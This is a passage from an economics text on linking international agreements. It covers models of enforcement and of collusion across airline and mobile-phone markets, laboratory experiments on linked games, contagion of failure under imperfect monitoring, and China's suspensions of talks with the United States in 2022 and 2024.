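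For linkage to create enforcement, governments must therefore also give enough weight to the harm. Limão infers that linkage is unlikely to create enforcement for poor countries, which may give the harm little weight. Governments may care about harm for reasons of conscience as well as physical damage. If people in one country are distressed by child labour in another, his model treats that distress like smoke crossing the border, so a trade sanction against child labour might create enforcement. He expects demands for linkage to grow as countries become richer and care more about conditions abroad.

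The last condition is that lobbies for industries competing with imports are weak. A government that favours these producers dislikes taxing them, especially when a tariff has increased their output, since the tax then falls on more goods. If the lobby is powerful enough, this effect outweighs the others, and a government that raises its tariff has more reason to cut its pollution tax, so the two breaches reinforce each other. Environmental groups that team up with protected industries to demand trade penalties may therefore undermine the enforcement they want.

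The conditions are hard to check, and Limão admits that establishing whether governments care enough about a harm, or whether lobbies are too strong, would require examining each case. His proof that a country gains less by cheating on both issues covers any degree of complementarity between its own tariff and pollution tax. But his proof that losing cooperation on both does more harm covers only cases in which that complementarity is absent or slight. The conditions suggest that linkage may have more scope in regional trade agreements than in the WTO, because much pollution is regional and even a small country can influence prices in its own region. Limão thinks this may explain why regional linkage has been more common and less contentious.

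### Substitutes and complements

Spagnolo finds that linkage creates enforcement when issues are substitutes, and Limão finds that it does so when policies are complements. These findings are compatible because Spagnolo and Limão measure different things. Spagnolo asks whether a higher payoff on one issue lowers the value of a higher payoff on another. Cheating raises the immediate payoff on both issues.

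Limão compares the policies themselves. A government cheats by raising its tariff or lowering its pollution tax, so the two policies move in opposite directions. If he had measured the pollution a government permits instead of the tax it charges, his complements would have become substitutes. Both results require that a government gains less from cheating on one issue if it has already cheated on the other.

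A tariff and a domestic tax can also serve the same purpose. If a government has promised to cut its tariff on cars, it can keep some of the benefit by subsidising its own car makers, which lowers imports without changing the tariff. Josh Ederington studied this problem in a 1998 paper that Limão summarises. In his model, governments cooperate only because each would otherwise use a tariff or a production tax to lower the price it pays foreigners. Linking the two policies leads to the same outcome as keeping them separate, because the tariff is the more effective tool for that purpose.

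In 2001 Ederington extended the analysis to cross-border pollution and asked how patient governments must be to sustain the best possible policies on both trade and pollution. If governments can set policies only for imported goods, linking the two agreements does not change how patient they must be. If they can set policies only for exported goods, separate agreements require more patience, so linking helps. Limão objects that this comparison covers only full cooperation, and that governments able to sustain full cooperation through separate agreements have no reason to link them. His own test applies when governments fall short of full cooperation.

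### Leaving an issue to a separate agency

In his 2001 paper on treaties, Spagnolo concludes that one "grand international agreement" covering every issue is usually best, and that rules against linkage, such as the limits on cross-retaliation in trade law, can only reduce welfare. His model assumes full information and leaves out the costs of negotiating and running a complex agreement. He makes an exception for issues that are complements, meaning that success on one makes success on the other worth more. Agreements on a shared railway and the port it serves might be an example.

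Linking complements does not reduce the enforcement available. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, an earlier version of the paper, stated that it does, and the 2001 version corrects this. Cheating on two complements at once is especially tempting, but a government can do that whether or not a treaty links them. In the two identical markets, suppose a party values a total payoff of x at x². Deterring cheating in one market requires a δ of at least 0.625, and deterring cheating in both requires 0.75. Because a party can cheat in both markets whether the threats are separate or linked, δ must be at least 0.75 in either case.

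The government would benefit from being able to promise never to cheat on both issues at once. Spagnolo proposes handing each issue to an independent national agency with the same aims as the government but no power over the other issue. Each agency can cheat only on its own issue, so cooperation needs a δ of only 0.625. At δ = 0.7, two agencies could keep two agreements that a single government could not.

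If the two agencies could also threaten to end both agreements after any breach, the threshold would fall further, to about 0.56, because a country that breached would gain on only one issue but lose on both. Linkage does harm only if three conditions hold. It must rule out separate agencies, for example because one treaty needs one ministry to run it. The issues must be about equally hard to enforce, since otherwise separating them would give up the chance to use slack from one to enforce the other. And the agencies must be unable to coordinate their breaches.

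Delegating policy to an agency does little to make a government's promise credible if the government can change the agency's instructions whenever it wants to cheat. In Spagnolo's model, a law requiring parliament to debate and approve any change is enough to prevent this. He also argues that a government may gain by appointing "more conservative" officials, such as strict central bankers, if this makes a breakdown of cooperation worse for the government and so strengthens the threat of one.

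Other models give less encouraging results. In *Strategic Delegation and International Permit Markets*, two countries decide whether to merge their markets for pollution permits, then appoint agents to decide how many permits to issue. Each government has an incentive to appoint an agent who cares less about the environment than it does. This model links markets rather than threats, but governments could also be tempted to appoint lax officials under a treaty.

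Conconi and Perroni, in *Do Credible Domestic Institutions Promote Credible International Agreements?*, find that a government's ability to commit itself at home does not necessarily help it cooperate abroad. Good policies may be easiest to sustain when countries cannot commit at home, particularly if each country's policies strongly affect the others. One possible reason is that a country with reliable institutions may do fairly well after an agreement collapses, which raises P in the incentive constraint and leaves the country with less to lose.

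### Who pays for a linked agreement

A link can raise the total gain and still leave some people worse off. When a link raises both tariffs and pollution taxes in Limão's model, buyers of imported goods lose because both raise prices. Payments could make up the loss, but governments may have no practical way to make them. Voters who expect to lose, or their representatives, may block the link. The US Congress, for example, has voted on whether the president's fast-track authority to negotiate trade agreements should extend to environmental and labour issues.

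Even a small switching cost can keep governments from linking agreements. Very patient governments already cooperate fully under separate threats, and very impatient ones can't cooperate with or without linkage, so neither gains enough to justify switching. Governments in between gain more when linkage creates enforcement than when it only moves enforcement between issues, because they can lower tariffs and raise pollution taxes together, and fewer groups have a reason to object.

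Governments of poorer countries have opposed linkage proposals from richer ones. If linkage only moves enforcement from trade to standards, a poorer country could face higher tariffs on its exports in return for standards that richer countries value more. Linkage that creates enforcement would ease this problem, but Limão's conditions for it are least likely to hold for the countries that object, since they may give less weight to the harm the standards are meant to prevent. Limão's model assumes two identical countries, so it cannot show how rich and poor countries would divide the costs.

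Linkage may give poorer countries something to bargain with. In 1997, Abrego, Perroni, Whalley and Wigle simulated negotiations between a "North" that values the environment highly and a "South" that holds most of the environmental assets, such as forests. According to Limão, they advised the South to seek joint deals on trade and the environment, because the North would have to lower its trade barriers to get the environmental protection it wanted. This is an argument about negotiation linkage, since the simulation covers a single bargain and leaves open whether the North would keep its tariffs down afterwards. The South could enforce the deal only if it could stop protecting the environment after a breach and the North would still care.

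Poorer countries can sometimes use linked punishments. The WTO authorised Ecuador to suspend its intellectual property obligations towards the European Union in retaliation for the EU's rules on banana imports. This gave Ecuador a threat outside trade in goods, though permission to retaliate is not evidence that the EU gave way.

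## What firms and experimental subjects do when their dealings are linked

The case for linkage depends on people noticing when a breach in one area will hurt them in another, and acting on it. Researchers can test this by studying firms that keep prices high together, because some pairs of companies compete in one market and others in hundreds.

### Airlines that meet on many routes

Evans and Kessides (1994), in *Living by the "Golden Rule"*, studied fares on the 1,000 largest domestic routes in the United States. They gave each route a contact score, the number of routes shared by a pair of airlines flying it, averaged over all such pairs. Fares were higher on routes with higher scores. A route at the 75th percentile had a score 128 higher than one at the 25th, and its fares were about 5% higher. People in the industry spoke of a "golden rule" that would explain this. Under this rule,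 an airline doesn't start a price war on a rival's route because the rival can start one on the airline's own routes.

Ciliberto and Williams (2014), in *Does multimarket contact facilitate tacit collusion?*, re-examined the question using a 10% sample of domestic tickets from 2006 to 2008, covering 17 airlines. In the 2012 version, they first repeated the older analysis on the 1,000 largest routes. The same difference in contact now went with fares about 3% higher, or roughly $7 on the average fare of $223.

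### Whether contact raises fares or follows them

The comparison is hard to interpret because airlines choose their routes. If a route has many business travellers who will pay a lot to arrive on time, fares there will be high, and the big national airlines, which already share hundreds of routes with each other, will all want to fly it. The route will then combine high contact with high fares even if no airline has ever held back from competing for fear of retaliation. Economists call this an endogeneity problem, because the supposed cause (contact) partly results from the same conditions as the supposed effect (fares).

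Evans and Kessides compared each route with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything permanent about the route. This doesn't help if a local boom raises fares and draws in the big airlines in the same year.

Ciliberto and Williams therefore looked for something that affects which airlines fly a route but doesn't respond to its fares, and chose airport gates. Airlines lease gates for long periods, often more than 20 years, and the leases are hard to get out of. When American Airlines tried to give up its gates at Dallas Love Field, the airport made it pay until the lease ran out in 2011. An airline's gates at the two ends of a route help predict whether it flies there, and it usually leased them long before current demand conditions arose. Using only the differences in contact that gates predict, Ciliberto and Williams estimated that the same increase in contact raises fares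 by 6.5%, or by 8.5% when they excluded routes with a single airline.

That is larger than the original estimate, but the size depends heavily on the method. On the same routes with at least two airlines, comparing each route with itself over time gave an effect of less than 1%. Adding the single-airline routes back made that estimate negative, because a monopoly route has a contact score of zero and a high fare. The gates are also an imperfect solution, since they affect how many rivals a route has as well as which ones, and fewer rivals usually means higher fares with or without any fear of retaliation.

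Ciliberto and Williams also estimated how far each pair of airlines coordinated. Their measure runs from 0, when each airline considers only its own profit in setting fares, to 1, when the two set fares as a single company would. American and JetBlue, with 84 shared routes, scored 0.06, while American and Delta, with 855, scored 0.86. By their formula, a pair needs about 550 shared routes to reach 0.5, and beyond about 1,000, more shared routes add very little because the pair already coordinates almost fully.

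These scores come from a model that estimates the airline's cost per passenger, which outsiders can't observe. The median estimate is $106 assuming competition, $61 assuming full collusion, and $75 if coordination can vary with contact. The same fares could therefore reflect high costs and competition or low costs and collusion. The pairs with the highest scores are also mostly the older national airlines, while the pairs with low scores usually include a low-cost carrier, so it's hard to be sure that the number of shared routes explains the difference in scores.

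Theory gives a further reason for caution. Bernheim and Whinston's irrelevance result implies that contact across markets should help firms collude only where one market has slack that another lacks, and a count of shared routes doesn't measure slack.

Eizenberg and colleagues tried to measure the effect directly by studying packaged hummus and instant coffee in Israel, two products with the same two leading firms. From 43 months of sales data they estimated how shoppers respond to prices, then calculated what each firm would gain by undercutting the other and lose in the price war that followed. They added up the constraints for the two products to see whether higher prices became sustainable. This method avoids the endogeneity problem because it doesn't need contact to vary. The possible effect on prices was small, partly because neither firm had the stronger brand in one product and the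 weaker brand in the other. The calculation depends on an assumed discount factor and an assumed punishment.

### Mobile telephone duopolies

The early American mobile telephone industry is a cleaner case in one respect, because the federal regulator licensed exactly two companies in each local market, so the number of rivals couldn't vary with how attractive the market was. Parker and Röller (1994), in *Collusive Conduct in Duopolies*, a working paper published in 1997, first estimated how competitively the two companies behaved in each market, then looked for the causes of the differences. Prices were well above the level expected from two firms that don't cooperate. Contact in other markets and cross-ownership, where competitors own stakes in each other's businesses, were both important in explaining the differences. Cross-ownership gives a company a reason to avoid a price war even if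 it fears no retaliation.

Studies like this show high prices but not how the companies coordinate. Busse (2000), in *Multimarket Contact and Price Coordination in the Cellular Telephone Industry*, identified a pricing pattern that seemed to let companies coordinate across markets. It raised prices by about 7–10%, and she ruled out several explanations that involve no cooperation. This comes closer to showing linkage than a correlation between contact and price does, because it concerns how firms connected their markets.

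But Jung and Duso (2004), in *Product Market Competition and Lobbying Coordination in the U.S. Mobile Telecommunications Industry*, found that companies in the same industry behaved as they would if they met only once, and that legal price caps were holding prices down on average. Where a cap binds, it is harder to tell from prices whether companies would have cooperated without it. The disagreement seems to come mainly from the models, and I would put little weight on any single estimate of how collusive this industry was.

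Prices can also rise across markets without any threat. *Mergers with Intermediation*, a recent working paper, examines hospitals bought by owners whose other hospitals are in different areas. Prices at the acquired hospitals often rise, and ordinary market power doesn't explain the increase. Sometimes prices rise because an insurer sells to employers with staff in both areas, so it needs both hospitals and has less bargaining power with their common owner.

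### Two games with one partner

An experiment avoids the endogeneity problem because the experimenter decides who meets whom. Montez and colleagues had 436 undergraduates in Lausanne play the hard and easy games side by side. Some students played both games with one partner, and the others played each game with a different partner. Each arrangement was combined with a 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 probability of another round, which made six treatments, and each student took part in only one.

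Every match lasted at least three rounds, because it takes one round to cooperate, a second to cheat and a third to react. After that a computer decided at random whether the match continued. When a match ended, students got new partners, and they played at least 100 rounds in total. They earned 31 Swiss francs on average.

The clearest prediction was for a probability of 0.5, which lies between the threshold for the linked games (0.375) and the threshold for the hard game alone (0.52). At that probability, only students with one partner should have been able to cooperate in the hard game. The team registered this prediction before collecting data, but cooperation in the hard game was no higher with one partner than with two. The number of partners made no measurable difference to average cooperation in either game at any of the three probabilities.

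Yet the students did link the games. The next table covers students who had cooperated in both games but had a partner defect in one of them. It gives the percentage who chose each response in the following round.

| Probability of another round | Partners | Cooperated in both games | Defected in one | Defected in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | One | 18 | 39 | 43 |
| 0.1 | Two | 16 | 57 | 27 |
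| 0.5 | One | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| 0.5 | Two | 17 | 68 | 15 |
| 0.9 | One | 43 | 37 | 20 |
| 0.9 | Two | 37 | 55 | 8 |

Students with two partners mostly treated the games separately. Students with one partner were more likely to defect in both games, but also more likely to leave a defection unpunished. At 0.5, only a quarter of them carried out the punishment that the theory relies on, so a student who cheated in one game had a fair chance of keeping the partner's cooperation in the other.

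The results differed accordingly. The table below shows how often rounds ended in mutual cooperation when the probability of another round was 0.5. Its last two columns come from a second experiment.

| Mutual cooperation in | Simultaneous, one partner | Simultaneous, two partners | Sequential, one partner | Sequential, two partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both games | 24% | 14% | 41% | 23% |
| Hard game only | 1% | 7% | 3% | 8% |
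| Easy game only | 17% | 26% | 7% | 29% |
| Neither game | 58% | 53% | 49% | 40% |

Full cooperation and full failure were both more common with one partner than with two, and results in between were rarer. Students with two partners earned only about 2 points less per round, out of roughly 180, a difference well within chance. Having one partner helped no more in the second half of the session than in the first, so students weren't slowly learning to use the link.

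### Giving the link its best chance

A defender of the theory could object that the hard game was almost sustainable without a link, since 0.5 is barely below 0.52. The second experiment largely answers this objection. Montez and colleagues had 128 new students play the sequential version described earlier, with the hard game first. In that version, the threshold for the linked games is 0.06, far below 0.5.

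With one partner, cooperation in the hard game rose from 42% to 59%, significantly more than with two partners. But students with two partners cooperated slightly more in the easy game. Over both games, the rates were 60% and 57%, which did not differ significantly.

The appendix to Laferrière and colleagues' paper contains the most direct evidence of punishment across games. It covers students in the second experiment who had cooperated in both games and reached mutual cooperation in the hard one. Among those with one partner, 51% defected in the hard game in the round after the partner cheated in the easy game, compared with 6% after the partner cooperated in it. Among those with two partners, the figures were 26% and 18%.

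That is a substantial threat, but it deterred little cheating. Students with one partner still saw that partner cheat in the easy game 20% of the time, compared with 22% for students with two partners. In the sequential version, this is also the most profitable way to cheat.

### Other experiments

Earlier laboratory studies reviewed by Montez and colleagues had mixed results on whether contact in several markets increases cooperation. Phillips and Mason (1992 and 1996) found some support for the idea, Güth and colleagues (2016) found no effect, and Yang and colleagues (2016) found a negative one.

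Differences in design explain some of the disagreement. Among these experiments, only Yang and colleagues' ended the games at random, which experimenters do to give every player the same known chance of another round. But it compared students playing one prisoner's dilemma with students playing two at once, and people playing two games may cooperate less simply because they have more to think about. The Lausanne students all played two games, so the comparison between having one partner and having two avoids this problem.

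In *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games*, Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2025) replaced one of the prisoner's dilemmas with a stag hunt. In this game both players do best by joining a common effort, and neither gains by dropping out if the other stays in. But each may drop out for fear that the other will. In theory, players can use the stag hunt to support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without putting the stag hunt at risk.

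In the laboratory, playing a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt with the same partner could reduce cooperation in the first and coordination in the second, and it lowered earnings. Many students punished a defection only in the game where it happened, which was too weak to prevent defections, but enough others punished across games to disrupt play in both. These results were worse than those of the first experiments, where the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. They suggest taking particular care when linking other issues to agreements that already hold because everyone wants to do what the others do, such as a shared technical standard.

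### From students to governments

The Lausanne students could not talk to each other, so none could announce that cheating in one game would end cooperation in both. Each had to guess the partner's rule from a few rounds of play. A treaty can state the rule in advance, and Montez and colleagues note that earlier experiments found communication to affect cooperation. The Lausanne experiments are therefore better evidence about unspoken links than about written ones. But even a written link depends on the injured party carrying out the punishment, and many students who could have punished their partners chose not to.

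The stakes were also too small to test Spagnolo's argument that linkage creates enforcement. That argument depends on a party minding a second loss more when it has already suffered a first, and Montez and colleagues point out that nobody feels this over a few francs. A government that lost a trade agreement and a security agreement in the same year might well react that way.

Airlines are more like governments than the students were. They have large sums at stake, have dealt with each other for decades, and employ specialists to watch their rivals. That may be why contact across several markets seems to help them more than it helped the students, if the field estimates are right. But fare cuts on different routes are the same kind of action, and one pricing department can order them all. A government that wants to answer a pollution breach with a tariff needs its trade ministry to harm the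 country's own exporters over a treaty that another ministry handles.

In one respect, laboratory conditions were more favorable to linkage than those governments face. Students saw exactly what their partners had done after every round, so nobody punished a partner for a defection that never happened. Governments rely on satellite images, customs records and the other side's own reports, which can be wrong.

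## How failure spreads between linked agreements

After a storm, an inspector on the lake finds more factory waste in the water than the pollution agreement allows. The neighbour's factories may have switched off their filters, or the rain may have washed old waste out of the soil. Economists call this imperfect monitoring, meaning that a party sees a bad outcome and can't tell cheating from bad luck. If the two governments have linked pollution to trade, one misread sample can end both agreements. Contagion occurs when a breach in one area, or a mistaken sign of one, ends cooperation in the others.

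### One false alarm, two lost agreements

Thomas illustrates the problem with two markets in which firms keep prices high under a grim trigger. Each market has an independent 1/4 chance of a false alarm, a fall in sales that looks like cheating when nobody has cheated. If the firms treat the markets separately, a false alarm ends cooperation only where it occurs. If they link the markets, a false alarm in either one ends cooperation in both. Linking therefore raises the chance that cooperation has ended in both markets after one period from 1/16 to 7/16, while the chance that it survives in both stays at 9/16.

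| | Both agreements alive | One alive | Neither alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 9/16 | 6/16 | 1/16 |
| Linked | 9/16 | 0 | 7/16 |

With or without the link, both agreements survive only if neither market has a false alarm, which has a probability of 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. When only one market has a false alarm, the link ends both agreements instead of one, so the expected number of surviving agreements falls from 1.5 to 1.125. If play continues, a separate agreement lasts four periods on average before its first false alarm, compared with about 2.3 for a linked pair.

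The firms can't solve this by ignoring bad signs, because a firm that expected no reaction would cheat. However, Thomas calls these strategies "too simple" because a grim trigger punishes far more than necessary.

### What mistaken punishment costs

Thomas models two firms that sell the same good and can't see each other's prices, to find the mildest punishment that still deters cheating. With probability α, no customers come in a given period. A firm that sells nothing doesn't know whether customers stayed away or its rival undercut it.

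When customers come, each firm earns 50, as in Thomas's earlier example, and a firm that undercuts the other earns 50 more. To deter undercutting, a period without sales must cost each firm at least 50 in later profit, measured in today's value. But sales also fail by chance with probability α, and firms that never cheat still lose this 50 when that happens. If α is 0.4, a firm earns 0.6 × 50 = 30 a period on average and loses 0.4 × 50 = 20 to price wars that neither firm caused by cheating, which leaves 10.

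If δ is 0.8, an income of 10 a period is worth 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 in total. The punishment only starts next period, so it has to take away 50/0.8 = 62.5, valued at that time, which is more than the market is worth. The firms therefore can't keep the price high in this market alone.

Suppose the same firms also meet in a clean market, where customers always come and each firm earns 50 a period, for a total value of 250. The firms can use a short price war there as the missing punishment. They can then keep prices high in both markets, which together are worth 300 to each firm. The table gives this combined value for three levels of bad luck in the noisy market.

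| Chance of bad luck in the noisy market | Best separate agreements | Linked agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 375 | 375 |
| 0.4 | 250 | 300 |
| 0.6 | 250 | 200 |

At 0.6 the link still deters cheating, but each firm earns only 20 a period in the noisy market and loses 30 to price wars that start when no one has cheated, so the firms do better to give up on the noisy market and protect the clean one. Adding up the two incentive constraints would not reveal this, because the pooled constraint still holds at 0.6.

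At 0.25, punishment within the noisy market is enough, so linking adds nothing even though the clean market has plenty of slack. Bad signs arrive just as often with linking as without it, and the firms must lose just as much profit after each one, whichever market the loss comes from.

In this model, a clean agreement should support a noisy one only if the noisy one can't survive alone and false alarms are not too common. The limit of one half depends on Thomas's payoffs, and a stronger temptation to cheat would lower it. A later paper by Thomas and Willig (2006), which Montez and colleagues summarise, similarly concludes that if the parties observe actions in one game very imperfectly, the losses from contagion outweigh the gains from linkage. The parties may then want to avoid the link if they can.

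Failure can also spread without any mistake or retaliation. *International Antitrust Enforcement and Multi-Market Contact* studies cartels in different countries whose markets are connected through demand. When an authority stops one cartel, the cartel in the adjacent market can break up from within. A promise not to retaliate across agreements would not prevent this, because the payoffs themselves are connected.

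### Forgiving one bad sign and punishing two

A link can also make mistaken punishment rarer. According to Thomas, Gertner and McCutcheon (1994) found that firms can gain by linking two identical markets if neither firm can see changes in demand. With perfect monitoring, linking identical markets gives firms no gain.

This example has two noisy markets, each with the 1/4 chance of a false alarm from the first example. The payoffs are those of Thomas's model, and δ is again 0.8.

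| Rule | Value of both markets to each firm |
|---|---|
| Separate; any bad sign ends cooperation in that market for good | 187.5 |
| Linked; any bad sign ends cooperation in both for good | 0 |
| Separate; the mildest punishment that deters cheating | 250 |
| Linked; punish only when both markets show a bad sign | 312.5 |
| No mistaken punishment at all | 375 |

The second rule is worth nothing because neither firm would follow it. If both did, the two markets would be worth 136 to each. A firm that undercuts in both markets gains 75 on average. It loses only 61 in later profit, because a false alarm is likely to end cooperation soon anyway.

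The fourth rule works because a firm that cheats in one market can't know whether the other market will have a bad period at the same time. It risks a 1/4 chance of a punishment that cuts the value of the two markets from 312.5 to 62.5, which is just enough to deter it. Two false alarms coincide only one time in 16, so honest firms lose 12.5 a period to mistaken punishment instead of 25.

Kobayashi and Ohta (2012), in *Optimal collusion under imperfect monitoring in multimarket contact*, proved that when two firms collude in any number of markets under the best symmetric rule, their total loss from noise equals the loss they would have in the market where cheating is most tempting, if that were their only market. With ten markets, the average loss per market would be a tenth of that.

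Matsushima's *Multimarket Contact, Imperfect Monitoring, and Implicit Collusion* (1998 working paper, published 2001) showed that firms meeting in enough markets can come close to full cooperation despite noisy signals, even if they are hardly more patient than perfect monitoring would require. Part of the reason is probably that the total number of bad signs across many agreements reveals widespread cheating. With 100 agreements and a false alarm rate of 1/4, an honest partner produces about 25 bad signs a period and very rarely more than 40. If cheating always produces a bad sign, a partner who cheats on 40 agreements produces about 55. Cheating on one agreement would still go unnoticed, but it would gain little.

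Governments seldom have 100 comparable agreements with each other. The rule in the table also stops working outside a fairly narrow range. If false alarms fall to 1 in 20, a firm can cheat in one market, trust that the other will look normal, and blame bad luck. To deter this, the punishment for two bad signs would have to destroy 1,250 of value, but the two markets together are worth at most 475. Adding a third market and punishing only when all three look bad also fails at the original false-alarm rate of 1 in 4, because the punishment would have to destroy 1,000 and the three markets are worth at most 562.5.

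The arithmetic also holds only if false alarms are independent. A recession that cuts imports and closes a filter factory would produce bad signs under a trade agreement and a pollution agreement at the same time, so the two together would be weak evidence of cheating.

Thomas found that the noisier agreement can even help the steadier one. With δ at 0.75 and false alarm rates of 0.4 and 0.1, firms that treat the markets separately can keep prices high only in the steadier market, which is worth 160. Linking the two markets raises the total to 220. A bad sign in the steadier market alone can go unpunished, because a firm that cheats there still has a 40% chance of causing bad signs in both. Cutting the higher false alarm rate from 0.4 to 0.2 would help more, making separate agreements worth 280, so a government that can afford better inspections should buy those before linking agreements.

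Such rules are also hard for people to apply. In simulations from *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe, 2025), players who learned to link two games with the same partner cooperated more. But the 316 British students in the paper's experiment cooperated less when they played both games at once than when they played one at a time.

### Two Chinese suspensions of talks with the United States

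In early August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as its territory. On 5 August China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded with eight measures, listed in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It cancelled talks between regional military commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on military safety at sea. It suspended climate talks and cooperation on criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and the repatriation of illegal immigrants.

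China said it halted the talks and cooperation because Pelosi had visited Taiwan despite its strong opposition. It had begun military exercises in six zones around the island the day before the halt, according to OPB's *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi’s Taiwan visit* (2022), and Chinese officials told state media that missiles had flown over Taiwan. China and the United States resumed their climate talks after Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Bali that November. The military talks and cooperation on drugs did not resume until the two presidents met again in California in November 2023.

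China and the United States held nuclear arms-control talks on 6 November 2023. They had announced no further round by January, when a White House official urged Beijing to respond to American ideas on reducing risk, according to a report carried by SpaceWar. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China would hold off discussing a new round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan, and that "the responsibility fully lies with the US", according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). When Biden and Xi met in Peru that November, they still agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

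Neither case is exactly like the storm on the lake, because both governments knew that Pelosi had landed and that the arms sales had taken place. They disagreed about whether these acts broke a promise. At least in 2022, it was also unclear who was responsible. The US president can't order a speaker of the House to stay home, so for the White House the visit was partly outside its control, but China treated it as an act of the United States.

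### Enforcement, protest or leverage

A suspension counts as enforcement if the other side broke an obligation it had accepted and could have expected this penalty. In 2024, China had a better case for calling its suspension of nuclear talks enforcement. Two days before the announcement, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian called US arms sales to Taiwan a serious violation of the joint communiqués between the two countries, especially that of 17 August 1982 (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 15, 2024*, 2024). In the 1982 communiqué, the United States said it intended to reduce these sales gradually. American governments have treated this as conditional on China's peaceful approach to the island, so the two sides disagree about the obligation. The communiqué also doesn't make suspending nuclear talks the penalty for a violation.

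The timing also raises doubts about whether the arms sales caused the suspension. Wang (2024), in *Arms control consultations with US halted*, notes that American officials had already told the media that China had declined a follow-up meeting. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, describes the July statement as confirming that refusal. The Pentagon had reported the previous October that China was developing its nuclear arsenal faster than the United States had expected. A government that is expanding its arsenal may not want to discuss limits, and the arms sales to Taiwan would then give it a public reason to suspend talks it did not want. In that case, ending the sales would not have brought the talks back.

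China's 2024 suspension of arms control talks seems best described as leverage, because China withheld talks that the United States wanted more than China did. China gave up little by suspending them, and Washington had been asking for a response for months. But leverage usually comes with a demand, and China made only a general one. Asia News Network's *Beijing suspends arms control consultations with US* (2024) quotes Lin as saying that China was ready to talk "on the basis of mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation".

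The 2022 measures look more like a protest. The visit was over and the United States couldn't undo it, and the ministry listed no step that would restore the talks. It also left out trade, where China would have lost a great deal. A protest can still deter the next offence. The next speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 instead of going to Taipei. If China's response influenced that choice, the missiles are a likelier cause than the lost climate talks. The arms sales continued, as China's 2024 complaint confirms.

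Whatever the motive, the cancellations did harm in areas unrelated to Taiwan. The two largest emitters held no climate talks for three months, which hurt other countries as well. China also cancelled maritime meetings meant to prevent accidents between the two armed forces, and did so during exercises that made accidents more likely. When the two sides have fewer ways to ask what happened after a near-collision, each is more likely to mistake an accident for an attack, so contagion can make the next false alarm more likely.

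### Keeping a dispute from spreading

The simplest remedy is ring-fencing, in which governments keep an agreement separate so that disputes elsewhere don't affect it. The agreement then gets none of the enforcement that a link could supply. On the lake, the governments would lose their pollution agreement, and each would get 3 a period instead of 5. Ring-fencing is still worthwhile for an agreement that already holds by itself, or for one that helps the parties tell accidents from attacks. Two governments in dispute over chips would have that second reason to ring-fence their talks on AI accidents.

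Ring-fencing lasts only as long as both governments want it to. China could cancel the maritime meetings within days because no penalty protected them, and a penalty strong enough to protect them would have linked them to another issue.

A proportionate response keeps the link but limits the damage. Suppose the two lake governments agree that a pollution breach ends the pollution agreement but suspends the trade agreement for only one period. A government that cheats on pollution gains 3 but loses 2 from the end of the pollution agreement and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from the suspension of trade, so it is worse off. If the full punishment still applies to a breach of both agreements, a government that cheats on both is also worse off. After a false alarm on pollution, each government now loses 1.5 in trade instead of 3.

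Governments that use a short suspension instead of the full linked threat give up the margin for error. If δ falls from 0.5 to 0.45, the full threat still works, but the short suspension narrowly fails. Governments must also decide what the response should be proportionate to. A penalty equal to the harm is too small if half of all breaches go unnoticed, because the expected penalty is then only half the harm.

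Requiring a joint finding of breach before any punishment deals with the false alarm itself. Thomas's firms agree on when something has gone wrong, because a firm that sells nothing knows that its rival can tell. Governments often lack this shared knowledge. *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors* (Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2016) studies players who each receive their own signal and can't see the other's. In such a situation, a government that retaliates for a breach it thinks it saw appears to the other side to have started cheating. A joint finding would prevent this misunderstanding.

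Reaching a finding also takes time. If the lake governments need one extra period to do so, a government that cheats on pollution gains 3 now and 3 next period, worth a total of 4.5 today. Losing both agreements after that costs only 2.5, so the linked threat no longer deters cheating as it did without the delay. The accused government may also refuse to agree to the finding, which is why treaties often let a third party decide. The WTO requires a ruling and then an authorisation before a government retaliates. Its rules also limit retaliation to the value of the trade lost and direct it first at the sector where the breach occurred.

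Governments can also agree in advance on what they may suspend. Iwasaki and colleagues construct a strategy of this form, in which each player always cooperates in one group of games and punishes only in the others. The more bad signals a player sees, the more likely it is to punish. The players do better per game than with the best strategy known for a single game, but only if there are enough games.

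With two games, the list can lower the players' payoffs. Suppose each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation in each game, gains 0.2 by cheating, loses 0.2 if it alone cooperates, and misreads the other's action 10% of the time. At δ = 0.9, the formulas of Iwasaki and colleagues give each player about 1.65 a period with the protected game and 1.95 if the players handle the games separately.

With a list, a government also knows the most it can lose by cheating. The governments on the lake would have to list enough trade to cover the pollution agreement's shortfall of 1, and a government planning a breach would look for ways to gain more than that. If a list had protected only the maritime safety meetings in 2022, China would have lost very little of its ability to make this kind of threat, because losing the meetings endangered its own ships and aircraft too.

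## Whether a threat to punish in another area is believable

Suppose the neighbour's factories have switched off their filters, and both lake governments know it. Under the linked agreement, the injured government should now end low tariffs as well. Its own country would lose 3 a period by doing so, and the water would be no cleaner. If the neighbour expects the government not to carry out this punishment, it will cheat, no matter how much spare enforcement the trade agreement has in theory.

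In the model, both governments carry out the threat because each expects the other to do so. But that doesn't explain why they would keep expecting a trade war when they could talk and agree to avoid it.

Retaliation also usually hurts different people from those harmed by the breach. Lakeside towns lost their clean water, but a trade war would reduce exporters' sales and raise prices for shoppers. Both groups can lobby against retaliation, as they can when members of a climate agreement consider tariffs against outsiders. The people who gain from a trade war are mainly firms that compete with imports. They will support retaliation whether or not they care about the lake. Their support makes the threat more believable, but their gains also give them a reason to oppose ending the retaliation.

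### When both sides would rather forgive

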